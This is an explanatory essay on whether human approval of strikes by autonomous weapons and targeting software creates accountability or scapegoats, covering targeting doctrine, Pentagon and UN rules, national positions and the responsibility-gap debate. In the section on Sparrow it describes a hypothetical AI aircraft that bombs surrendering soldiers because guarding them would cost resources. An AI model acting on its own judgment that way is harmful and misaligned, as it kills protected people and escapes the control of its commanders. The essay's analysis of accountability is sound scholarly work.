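# Human approval of lethal force: does it create accountability or scapegoats?

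## What does a human in the loop of a weapon do, and what counts as accountability?

Armed forces use software to search video, radar and other data for things to attack, and some weapons can pick out a target and strike it unaided. Many governments, campaign groups and companies hold that a person must still approve, or at least control, a weapon's use of lethal force, partly so that someone can answer for it. Critics reply that a person who cannot really judge an attack, or stop it, only signs off on it and takes the blame. Nearly everyone in the debate wants humans to keep some control, but as Ekelhof noted in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), they disagree about what control means and whether it has to cover the weapon, some of its functions or each individual attack.

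Suppose software is scanning video from a drone above a road outside a town. It draws a box around a pickup truck and labels it an enemy vehicle carrying rockets. A person at a desk some distance away receives the image and the label, and has thirty seconds to approve a strike. This person is the approver, without whose consent the attack can't go ahead. The approver consents, and a missile destroys the truck, killing the driver and his passenger. The driver turns out to have been a plumber carrying a load of pipes.

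The approver had the last word, so they are the obvious person to hold accountable for that. But other people wrote the software, chose the thirty seconds and decided which kinds of vehicle justified a missile strike, mostly well before the truck set out.

### The targeting cycle

Militaries treat an attack as one step in a longer process. NATO doctrine divides that process into six phases, and a student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff lists the same six under almost the same names. Ekelhof, who attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, describes how the phases work in practice.

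The first phase sets objectives. NATO's political council decides what a campaign is for and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. The joint force commander turns these decisions into concrete tasks, with limits on harm to civilians.

The second phase is finding and vetting targets. Analysts study how some part of the enemy's system works and where it is weak, which can take many months. Vetting means checking whether the intelligence about a target is correct. Validation means assessing whether attacking it would be lawful, whether it would serve the commander's objectives, and what would happen if it were left alone. Targets that pass both checks go before a board that typically includes legal and political advisers, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends each one.

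In the third phase, specialists match a weapon to each target and estimate the likely harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander gives final approval and assigns the target to a unit. The fifth is the strike itself, which starts with more detailed planning and then follows a sequence that soldiers call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The sixth is an assessment of whether the attack worked and was lawful, and the results feed back into the objectives. In practice, the phases overlap and run in both directions.

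A person can be involved at almost any point in the cycle, and "approval" covers at least two acts. A commander approves a target for a list. Someone else, perhaps much later, consents to a particular engagement, meaning a single use of force by a weapon against a target. The approver at the desk performs only the second act, well into phase five.

Ekelhof thinks the debate about autonomous weapons has focused too much on phase five. Much of the selection happens in phase two, and an estimate in the article puts intelligence staff's share of targeting work at roughly 85 to 90 percent. This is a useful correction, but it fits a planned strike on an oil refinery better than it fits the truck, which was on nobody's list that morning. Instead of months of analysis, vetting and a board with its lawyer, there is one person with thirty seconds to decide, helped by whatever rules and limits the earlier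 phases supplied. Ekelhof describes a similar change when forces run out of prepared targets and start reacting to whatever turns up. Self-defence leaves even less time, and a crew under missile attack goes through no elaborate targeting process at all.

### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the sequence of steps from spotting a target to striking it, and people usually describe three positions a human can have relative to it.

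With a person *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack until that person approves. If the approver hesitates or the video link fails, the truck drives on. With a person *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself unless the person watching stops it. That person has the same screen and the same thirty seconds, but hesitating now kills the plumber instead of sparing him. With everyone *out of the loop*, the weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without anyone being able to step in, and there may be no screen to watch.

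All three exist. Warships carry close-in guns that fire on incoming missiles by themselves while a sailor supervises. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, was arguably an early case of a weapon with nobody in the loop. A more recent one is the V2U, a Russian drone that can reportedly find, choose and hit targets with no operator involved, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. (An operator is anyone who directly runs or supervises a weapon, whether or not they approve each engagement.)

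These positions depend more on the rules for using a weapon than on the weapon itself. The same Just Security article describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can fly a whole mission autonomously and which the company has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on whether to engage, which puts the person in the loop. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's categories, depending on their operating mode. A change in policy or settings can therefore move the human from one position to another without any change to the hardware.

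Even when humans are "out of the loop," somebody chose to launch the weapon and decided where and for how long it would operate.

### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After someone activates it, the weapon strikes when its sensors detect a match with a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not know in advance exactly what it will hit, when, or where. The definition does not require sophisticated technology, so it includes landmines. It also includes weapons supervised by a person "on the loop", because they will strike even if that person does nothing. The paper reports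 that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have such a supervisor.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets, which people then accept or reject. It may also filter information or forecast where enemy troops will move. The program that labelled the truck was a decision-support system, since it could not fire anything. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers or officials, argue that software that helps commanders identify targets is not a weapon system, because humans decide what to do with its output and then pass targets to the people who operate the weapons.

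The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support matters because errors cause harm differently in each. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe the risk from an autonomous weapon as direct. If it mistakes a plumber's pipes for rockets, it fires. With decision support the risk is indirect, since the mistake does harm only if a human acts on it. In principle that human is a safeguard, but Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a person who relies too heavily on the software can become a "passive approver" of its recommendations. If the approver accepts every label, the plumber dies, just as with an autonomous weapon.

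Networks also blur the line between decision support and an autonomous weapon. In September 2026 a group of government experts, meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, without an operator stepping in. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this description is loose. In a network of sensors, analysis programs and launchers, the part that spots a target today may only check it tomorrow, and a component might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it *could* feed one. The program that boxed the truck might be decision support as long as a person stands between it and the missile, but become part of an autonomous weapon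 once an engineer connects the two.

### Four questions about the dead plumber

People who ask who was "responsible" for the truck may be asking any of four things, and the answers can differ.

One question is who caused the deaths. The approver did, in part, but so did the engineer who trained the software, the officer who set the time limit, and whoever chose that road for the drone to watch. The software was also a cause. Deaths like these have many causes, so being one of them is weak evidence of fault.

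Moral responsibility is harder to establish because it depends on what a person knew, or should have known, and on whether they could have acted otherwise. An approver who saw children in the back of the truck and consented anyway is more to blame than one who saw a grey smudge beneath a label that had been right all week. Conceivably, nobody involved in the strike knew enough and controlled enough to deserve blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

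Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to paying compensation. It depends on which conduct the law attaches these consequences to, so either liability or moral responsibility can exist without the other. A state may owe compensation for an unlawful attack although no individual soldier committed a crime, and an approver may have been culpably careless without breaking any criminal law. The law does not let users transfer their obligations to the machine. In a submission to the UN, the ICRC stressed that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and remain accountable for judging whether their attacks are lawful.

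The last sense of accountability comes from political science. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about European Union officials, Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People whom the forum clears or praises have still been accountable, but if it had no power to impose consequences, Bovens would call the exercise a non-committal provision of information. He also denies that transparency is enough. If an army posts its strike footage online, the public can see it, but nobody has yet had to answer to a body entitled to ask why the strikes were made.

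In the case of the truck, accountability requires a person, a standard, evidence, a forum and a possible consequence. The approver is easy to identify if the system logs who was at the desk, but the designer of the approval system is harder to identify. The standard has to cover both what a competent approver should check in thirty seconds and whether anyone should have set that limit. The forum might be a court martial, an inquiry, a parliamentary committee or a superior officer. Consequences range from a reprimand to prison.

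Accountability can fail for lack of evidence. Investigators can tell from a log of the approver's click that somebody consented, but not what that person understood or would have noticed with another minute. An inquiry may also never start, because harm to civilians is not always visible from the air, as Ekelhof observes of the assessment phase, and finding it may take a visit to the site. If nobody visits, a civilian truck mistaken for an enemy vehicle stays recorded as one, and nobody has to explain the strike.

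### Fair blame and scapegoats

Even a forum with all five ingredients can get the answer wrong. *A dual-motive model of scapegoating*, a report of three psychology studies, defines scapegoating as giving a person or group "inordinate blame" for a bad outcome, so a scapegoat can be partly at fault. Whether blame is inordinate depends on how much control and knowledge the person had. Suppose the approver had time to zoom in on the truck but didn't, and so deserves some blame. If an inquiry punishes the approver for that lapse and also pursues the officer who set the time limit and the people who accepted unreliable software, the approver bears only a share of the blame. The approver becomes a scapegoat if the inquiry attributes the whole disaster to the failure to zoom in.

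The same studies point to two motives for such excess. People want to ease guilt about their own part in the harm, and they want a clear explanation for something that otherwise seems inexplicable. The experiments concerned environmental destruction and climate change, so they aren't evidence about how military inquiries work, but both motives could plausibly arise after a strike that several departments and an opaque program produced together. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails.

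A person's approval of a strike can have several outcomes. In one, the approver is a responsible agent: they had the time, information and authority to judge the strike, a forum examines how they used them, and they answer for their share, whether they are punished or acquitted. In another, the approver had little time, information or authority but takes most of the blame anyway, while the people who designed a process that left thirty seconds to decide move on to other work.

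The remaining possibility, that nobody is blamed, gets less attention, perhaps because there is no trial to report. The army confirms that a human approved the strike according to procedure, and the approver's name stays in a log that no outside body asks to see. The approver is not a scapegoat, but the plumber's family has no one to question.

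## Do current laws and policies require a person to approve each attack?

Current laws and policies mostly don't require a person to approve each attack. No general rule of international law requires this, and neither does the Pentagon's published policy, though people often assume that both do. The truck strike had an approver because an armed force decided to assign someone to that role.

Most written rules require humans to exercise judgment at some point, or to remain responsible afterwards. A government can meet either requirement without anyone approving a particular strike. The rules are therefore looser than the statements of officials, who often say that a human will always make the decision to kill, which suggests that someone approves each attack.

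International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires people who plan and carry out attacks to distinguish civilians from fighters, refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians, and take precautions. These duties apply to an attack, which can include many uses of force. An officer who orders a bombardment has to judge the bombardment as a whole rather than each shell. By the same reasoning, an officer might lawfully launch a weapon that searches a stretch of empty desert for tanks and destroys several that nobody has looked at. Launching it over a town could easily be unlawful because the officer would struggle to know in advance what it would hit, but the lack of a person approving each target would not by itself make the launch unlawful.

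### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that the design of any weapon with autonomous functions allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when and how to use force. The phrase doesn't specify who must exercise that judgment or when. A commander who decides where a weapon may search, for which targets and for how long has exercised some judgment, even if nobody sees the target before the weapon hits it.

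How much judgment is appropriate depends on the weapon and the mission. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write that a system shooting down drones during a heavy attack may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, over a crowded city. They read the directive as requiring that people be able to understand the weapon, and to step in and override it when necessary. Even on that reading, a human can be on the loop, supervising the weapon without having to approve each strike beforehand.

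The directive does require senior officials to approve certain autonomous *weapons*. A group that includes the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must review each one before the Pentagon formally develops it and again before the Pentagon fields it. This review would have little purpose if the policy banned all weapons without a human in the loop.

Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against things like incoming missiles, and systems that use jamming or other non-lethal means against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

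The missile that hit the truck would probably count as semi-autonomous, because software may find and rank possible targets as long as the operator decides which one to select. The requirements for legal review, testing and appropriate judgment would still apply. But the senior officials would not have to review the missile, so they might never ask whether thirty seconds was long enough.

The policy may be changing. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering the directive updated within 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an account of Washington Post reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. By late September the government had not published a new version.

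### The Senate's draft

In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee moved to put much of the directive into law through its draft of the defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which would make the rules harder for a president or defense secretary to rewrite. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that the design and use of weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

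The draft is more specific than the directive about what this involves. Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene in what it does or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The people in charge must receive enough data to monitor it. A weapon that attacks by itself while a person watches, ready to stop it, could meet all these requirements. The draft requires a human decision only for nuclear weapons, where it forbids using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. For everything else, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

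Its provisions on evidence may matter more for accountability. Systems would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If these rules covered the program that labelled the truck, investigators could find out what the program had detected, which a log of the approver's click wouldn't show. They might also learn that the program had mistaken pipes for rockets twice before, which would shift attention from the approver to whoever had kept it in service. Someone would still have to open an inquiry, however.

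The wording on responsibility is less reassuring. It refers to "commanders and operators", the people nearest the strike, and leaves out those who bought the software or set the time limit. The draft assigns realistic testing to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The committee finished its draft on June 10. The provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they remain in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

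### The UN text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. In 2019 the CCW's expert group adopted eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. A state could satisfy this principle with a person who approves each attack, a person who supervises the weapon, or a commander who launches it and then loses contact with it.

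The group then spent three years on a more detailed text. The version that it took into its 2026 sessions, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), holds that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is needed to keep the use of these weapons lawful. It suggests several ways to achieve this:

- a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements
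- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- a way to deactivate it in time, or a mechanism by which it disables itself

None of these requires a person to approve each attack. A cap on how many engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously would be pointless if a person had to approve every one. The draft also defines the weapons it covers as those that attack without an operator stepping in, so a duty to approve each engagement would outlaw the whole category. But the draft would prohibit only some weapons and uses, such as those whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

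The draft goes further on accountability than the 2019 principle. It requires states to ensure that individuals are accountable and to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents and acting on them. Because these mechanisms can be internal, a military could satisfy this requirement by investigating itself. States should also provide interfaces that operators can understand and training in what the weapon can and can't do.

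The experts adopted a less detailed text on 4 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats had rewritten it heavily in the final 15 hours and removed a demand that the weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). The text also lost a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). That requirement was probably the closest the 2026 text came to requiring approval, although a person might have met it by checking a list some hours before the strike. 谭 reports that the two countries each brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

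The provisions that survived still go beyond a statement of responsibility. The fullest description is in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents. The adopted elements call for human command and control, appropriate limits on targets, time and area, and the ability to stop a weapon where feasible. They also call for measures against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

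Delegations disagreed about how much of this was new. On the last day, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records, Italy described human judgment and control as exercised "directly or indirectly". Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply them.

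The definition also has an exception relevant to the truck. 日本時事新聞 reports that the definition does not cover cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and the timing. The chair explained that the exception also applies when personnel select a specific group of targets, such as one enemy formation, but not when they name only a class of objects and the machine chooses among them.

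The exception is reasonable when a pilot has studied a target and chosen when to strike. It is less reasonable when software finds a truck and a person has thirty seconds to agree. If that person's click counts as deciding on the target, the elements don't apply to the strike, and neither do their measures against automation bias, which this approver needs. The directive's exemption for semi-autonomous weapons has a similar effect. International humanitarian law applies either way, but adding an approver can move a weapon into a less closely regulated class, whether or not that person can judge much about the target.

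### The November conference

The next step was to decide whether to turn these elements into a treaty. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee to urge negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine countries, including China, abstained. However, the CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

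Its Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Magnus Løvold, who covered the talks, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) how the proposal was weakened. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. In the final hours, supporters offered first a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and then an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three on Saturday morning, the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

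The conference therefore told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to report in 2028. This is some progress on the previous mandate, under which the experts only collected elements for an instrument. The group will also recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, which would bind only the states that joined it. States have not agreed on the instrument's legal force, and any participating government can veto an agreement on it.

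A mandate to negotiate a treaty might not have led to a requirement that a person approve each attack, because the governments that wanted binding rules were mostly asking for bans on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest.

### What each side asks for

*The United States* wants people to remain responsible but wants the amount of judgment they must exercise to be flexible. According to Mako and Al-Thani's article for the Lieber Institute, its delegation rejected the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argues that the law already requires judgment where it matters, that no single threshold fits both a ship's missile defences and a drone over a city, and that fixed standards would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore them. In November it proposed a non-binding document, with a first version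 by the end of 2029. It holds that commanders, operators and those who design or approve a weapon remain accountable for it. This group is wider than the one named in the Senate draft, but the US position doesn't settle how to divide the blame among them.

*Russia* also accepts human control in principle. Its delegate told the September meeting that control helps ensure compliance with the law, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves. The delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Under this approach, each state would judge whether its own controls were good enough. The delegate didn't say who would be held responsible if they weren't.

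*China* has taken a more flexible position. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, indiscriminate, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, and able to evolve on their own. If the ban applies only to weapons with all five features, it would cover very few. China would accept weapons that humans can suspend at any time, so its position calls for human control in a broad sense but not for human approval of each strike. Its brief statement in September 2026 supported further rule-making by consensus and did not address accountability.

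*European governments* speak more about human decisions over life and death, but their detailed positions are more permissive than that language suggests. *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (Mako, Lieber Institute, 2026) reports that the EU wants humans to make decisions about lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable. Germany also holds that a human must decide over life and death, but adds that the required level of control depends on the weapon and its setting. France would ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. It accepts "partially autonomous" weapons if people exercise enough control across the life cycle, which can include programming, so an engineer's choices two years before a strike could count as part of that control.

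The United Kingdom's position is closer to that of the United States. It asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" and does not intend to develop weapons without it, but it has declined to support talks on a binding treaty. In 2025, France and Germany said they were ready to negotiate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that by November 2026 France was calling for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol.

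The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint weapons research and development, already makes meaningful human control over lethal decisions a condition of funding. But the EU's AI Act excludes military uses.

The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes firmer limits in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A weapon that works from a general profile may not detect the change.

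The ICRC does not ask for human approval of every engagement, so an autonomous weapon could still destroy a column of tanks. But its proposed ban would leave the choice to attack a particular person to a human. It would also bar autonomous weapons from attacking the plumber's pickup truck, because a pickup isn't military by nature. A human approver could still consent to a strike on the truck, and the proposal wouldn't give that approver any more time to decide. The ICRC holds that the people who use a weapon remain responsible for its use.

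Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, demands a treaty that requires meaningful human control, which roughly means that a person understands and influences an attack enough to be properly responsible for it. An early policy paper, from 2013, called for such control "over individual attacks", which sounds close to requiring approval. But one of its contributors later described this control as a set of processes and rules rather than physical control of the weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). The campaign's March 2026 statement to the experts, *Box V* (2026), welcomed the principle that responsibility can't pass to machines and treated meaningful human control as a condition of accountability.

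The campaign and the United States disagree about responsibility as well as treaty wording. The United States thinks commanders and operators remain responsible however much the machine does, and it worries that too much attention to control will obscure this. The campaign thinks people can fairly answer for an attack only if they had enough control over it. On the American view, the person who approved the attack on the truck remains answerable for it, perhaps along with others. On the campaign's view, an inquiry would first have to establish what the approver could have seen and done in thirty seconds.

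## Why might a human approver secure accountability?

An argument about criminal law underlies the idea that someone can fairly be held accountable for an attack only if a person controlled it. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters, and many lawful attacks also kill civilians, so a civilian's death doesn't prove that anyone committed a crime. A prosecutor must also prove the accused's state of mind, for instance that they meant to kill civilians or knew that the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians.

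Suppose nobody had been at the desk when the pickup truck came down the road, and the software had fired the missile by itself. The argument then runs as follows:

1. War crimes law punishes people for what they intended or knew, and not simply for harm they caused.
2. A machine has no intentions or knowledge of the kind the law means, so it can't be guilty.
3. If no person decided to attack this truck, there may be no person who intended or knew anything about the attack, and so nobody who meets the legal standard.
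4. Somebody should be answerable for a wrongful killing.
5. So a person should decide on each attack.

An officer who launched an autonomous weapon in order to kill civilians would still be guilty. The difficulty arises when the weapon kills a civilian even though everyone meant well. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) argues that if an autonomous weapon sank a cruise ship or shot down a passenger jet, and no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly, no one would be criminally liable under existing international law.

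The claim that somebody *should* be answerable needs its own defence, since people die in wartime accidents that were nobody's fault.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that we owe it even to our enemies that someone takes responsibility for killing them, because otherwise we treat them like vermin. He says their families deserve to know who was responsible and what the reasons were. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, but thinks it is wrong to use a type of weapon that *typically* leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.

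He imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. The AI understood the situation and had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so whom should we charge when the AI does it?

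The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the military that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

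The commander is a more natural person to hold responsible, and armies already do this with artillery. An officer who fires shells knows that some may land off target, and answers for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what it does without determining it. The officer would be taking the blame for a choice the officer didn't make.

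That leaves the machine, but Sparrow argues that punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and in a way that we would regret if that party turned out to be innocent. We could smash the robot or dock its wages, but unless it really suffered, this would only satisfy our wish for revenge. If it did suffer, it would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare us the loss of soldiers. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever become moral persons.

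Sparrow compares these robots to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices, so the adults in charge don't fully control what happens, but the child is too young to bear responsibility for it. He thinks blaming the commander anyway risks a grave injustice.

The argument applies only to very autonomous machines. Sparrow concedes that the weapons of his day were more like artillery, and a drone that matches shapes to a list of vehicles still seems more like an artillery shell than a child soldier. He also quickly infers that the officer isn't responsible for the deaths from the fact that the officer didn't control the machine's choice. A man who lets a vicious dog loose in a playground doesn't control whom it bites, but we still blame him for the bites.

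### The legal version

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes a similar case. Its argument requires only that the weapon sometimes does things its users didn't foresee, not that it has purposes of its own.

A crime consists of a criminal act (*actus reus*) and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). A robot could perform the act, for example by attacking civilians, but could not have the state of mind. International courts also generally try only humans. The person who launched the robot would be directly responsible only if they launched it intending to commit a crime, and the programmer usually wouldn't have intended one.

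Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, the doctrine under which a superior is liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime that they knew about or had reason to know about. Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles:

- A robot can't commit a crime, so there is no crime for the commander to have failed to stop.
- The commander may have had no warning. If one robot has mistaken a civilian for a fighter, it isn't clear whether that puts commanders on notice about every robot with the same software.
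- Punishing a robot is pointless, and preventing its attack may be impossible if it acts too fast.
- The doctrine requires effective control, which a commander may lose when communications fail.

Suing for damages would be hard too. In the United States, the military and its contractors enjoy broad immunity, and a victim would have to show that the weapon was defective, which civilian deaths alone don't prove. A no-fault scheme could compensate the plumber's family, but Human Rights Watch objects that it would neither punish anyone nor deter future attacks. It accepts that holding the state responsible would be relatively easy, but it wants individuals to answer as well, and quotes the Nuremberg Tribunal's remark that crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities".

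Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban fully autonomous weapons. It doesn't recommend adding an approver, but it excludes a weapon from its analysis if an operator exercises oversight, "effective review" and a veto over specific targets. So it treats a human with those powers as enough to avoid this particular accountability gap.

### The human as "accountability attractor"

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini give the human three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", the human catches errors that would otherwise kill civilians. As a "moral agency enactor", the human ensures that a moral agent, not an artefact, makes decisions about life and death. As an "accountability attractor", the human makes it possible to hold someone criminally responsible if the attack breaks the law.

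On one account, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur without that order. To know that they have such control, commanders must be confident that the battlefield resembles the one they planned for, and in a crowded, fast-changing place they often can't be. If the weapon then hits a school, they can plausibly say that they had no way of knowing it would. The manufacturers, programmers and weapons reviewers can each offer a similar excuse. A human approver who examined the particular target just before the strike would find that excuse harder to make.

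An army could also create an "attractor" by putting someone at a desk to absorb blame. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule this out by requiring that the person have enough control for others to "justly ascribe" criminal responsibility to them. The person approving the strike on the truck would need to be able to see what was on the road, understand why the software had labelled the truck a rocket carrier, and know what kinds of mistake the software makes. They would also need time to use this information and the authority to say no. Amoroso and Tamburrini ask designers to make the machine's processing and reasons understandable, and armies to train people in its limits.

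They also rank human control on a scale of five levels, from a person who selects the target and starts the attack to a weapon that does both alone. The truck's approver is at the middle level, where a program selects a target and a person must approve it. This falls short of their default rule, which requires a person to choose the target, though a program may suggest options. States could agree on exceptions, such as targets that people had already chosen during planning, or attacks in deserts and on the high seas where no civilians are present. An unplanned strike on a road outside a town fits neither. So under one of the more careful defences of human control, the kind of approval that people often mean by "a human in the loop" isn't enough unless states specifically agree to allow it.

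Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose a much less demanding arrangement, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the robots do, even if that agreement is the person's only causal link to their actions. This would guarantee that somebody is answerable, and someone who volunteered could hardly complain of being blamed without warning. But a general who signs such an agreement in January has no intention or knowledge concerning a truck the robots strike in June, so the signature wouldn't supply the state of mind that war crimes law requires.

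### Don't soldiers' mistakes go unpunished too?

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law who has advised the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, thinks the responsibility gap is real but not unique to autonomous weapons. Bo's *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* quotes Heller (2023), who argues that a soldier commits no war crime by attacking a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank", or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller thinks the gaps created by autonomous weapons should worry us only if they are "larger" than the ones we already have with human soldiers, and he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

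These mistakes are common. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that it accounted for 50 percent of civilian casualties in Afghanistan.

But "larger" could mean either more unpunished deaths or a higher share of deaths that go unpunished. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians and courts punish someone for two of those deaths, while machines fighting the same battles would kill five and courts would punish nobody. Using the machines would reduce unpunished deaths from eight to five but raise the unpunished share from 80 to 100 percent. Heller, who calls his position consequentialist, would presumably prefer the machines. A reader who agrees with Sparrow that each victim is owed someone who can be held responsible might not.

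Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, answered Heller in 2025. She agrees that the gap already exists and that courts have heard few cases about unlawful attacks on the battlefield, but says we don't have to accept this. She argues that the gap persists partly because the law mainly targets intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to pursue anything else. In her view, courts could rely more on whether a person foresaw the risk to civilians, and hold people liable for failing to supervise a system as well as for launching an attack.

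Bo also thinks it is a mistake to compare human errors with machine errors as if they were separate. People label the training data and decide which patterns of behaviour make someone a target, and the resulting software shapes what other people see and choose. If the strike on the truck was a mistake, the error may belong partly to whoever labelled the training images, as well as to the approver who trusted the result. Courts that ignore this could blame the wrong person. Bo also warns that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgment.

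In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) replies to Bo and two other critics on several points, but not on the responsibility gap. He accepts that teams of humans and machines raise legitimate worries, and says we want humans in the loop if we can't trust the weapons and out of it if we can.

Heller seems right about current law, which weakens the case for an approver. If the approver honestly believed the plumber's pipes were rockets, then on Heller's account there was no war crime, just as there would have been none if the software had fired alone. So for honest mistakes, which seem to be a large part of the problem, adding an approver may not give courts anyone they can convict. An inquiry could still question the approver, or a superior could discipline them. If courts adopted Bo's standards, an approver who ignored an obvious risk might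 also face a criminal charge.

### The chain of command

Another reply to Sparrow is that armies have always divided responsibility among many people. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military hierarchy spreads responsibility across its levels and limits the autonomy of those who act within it. If autonomous weapons operate inside that hierarchy, we can hold their creators and their civilian and military superiors responsible for what the weapons do.

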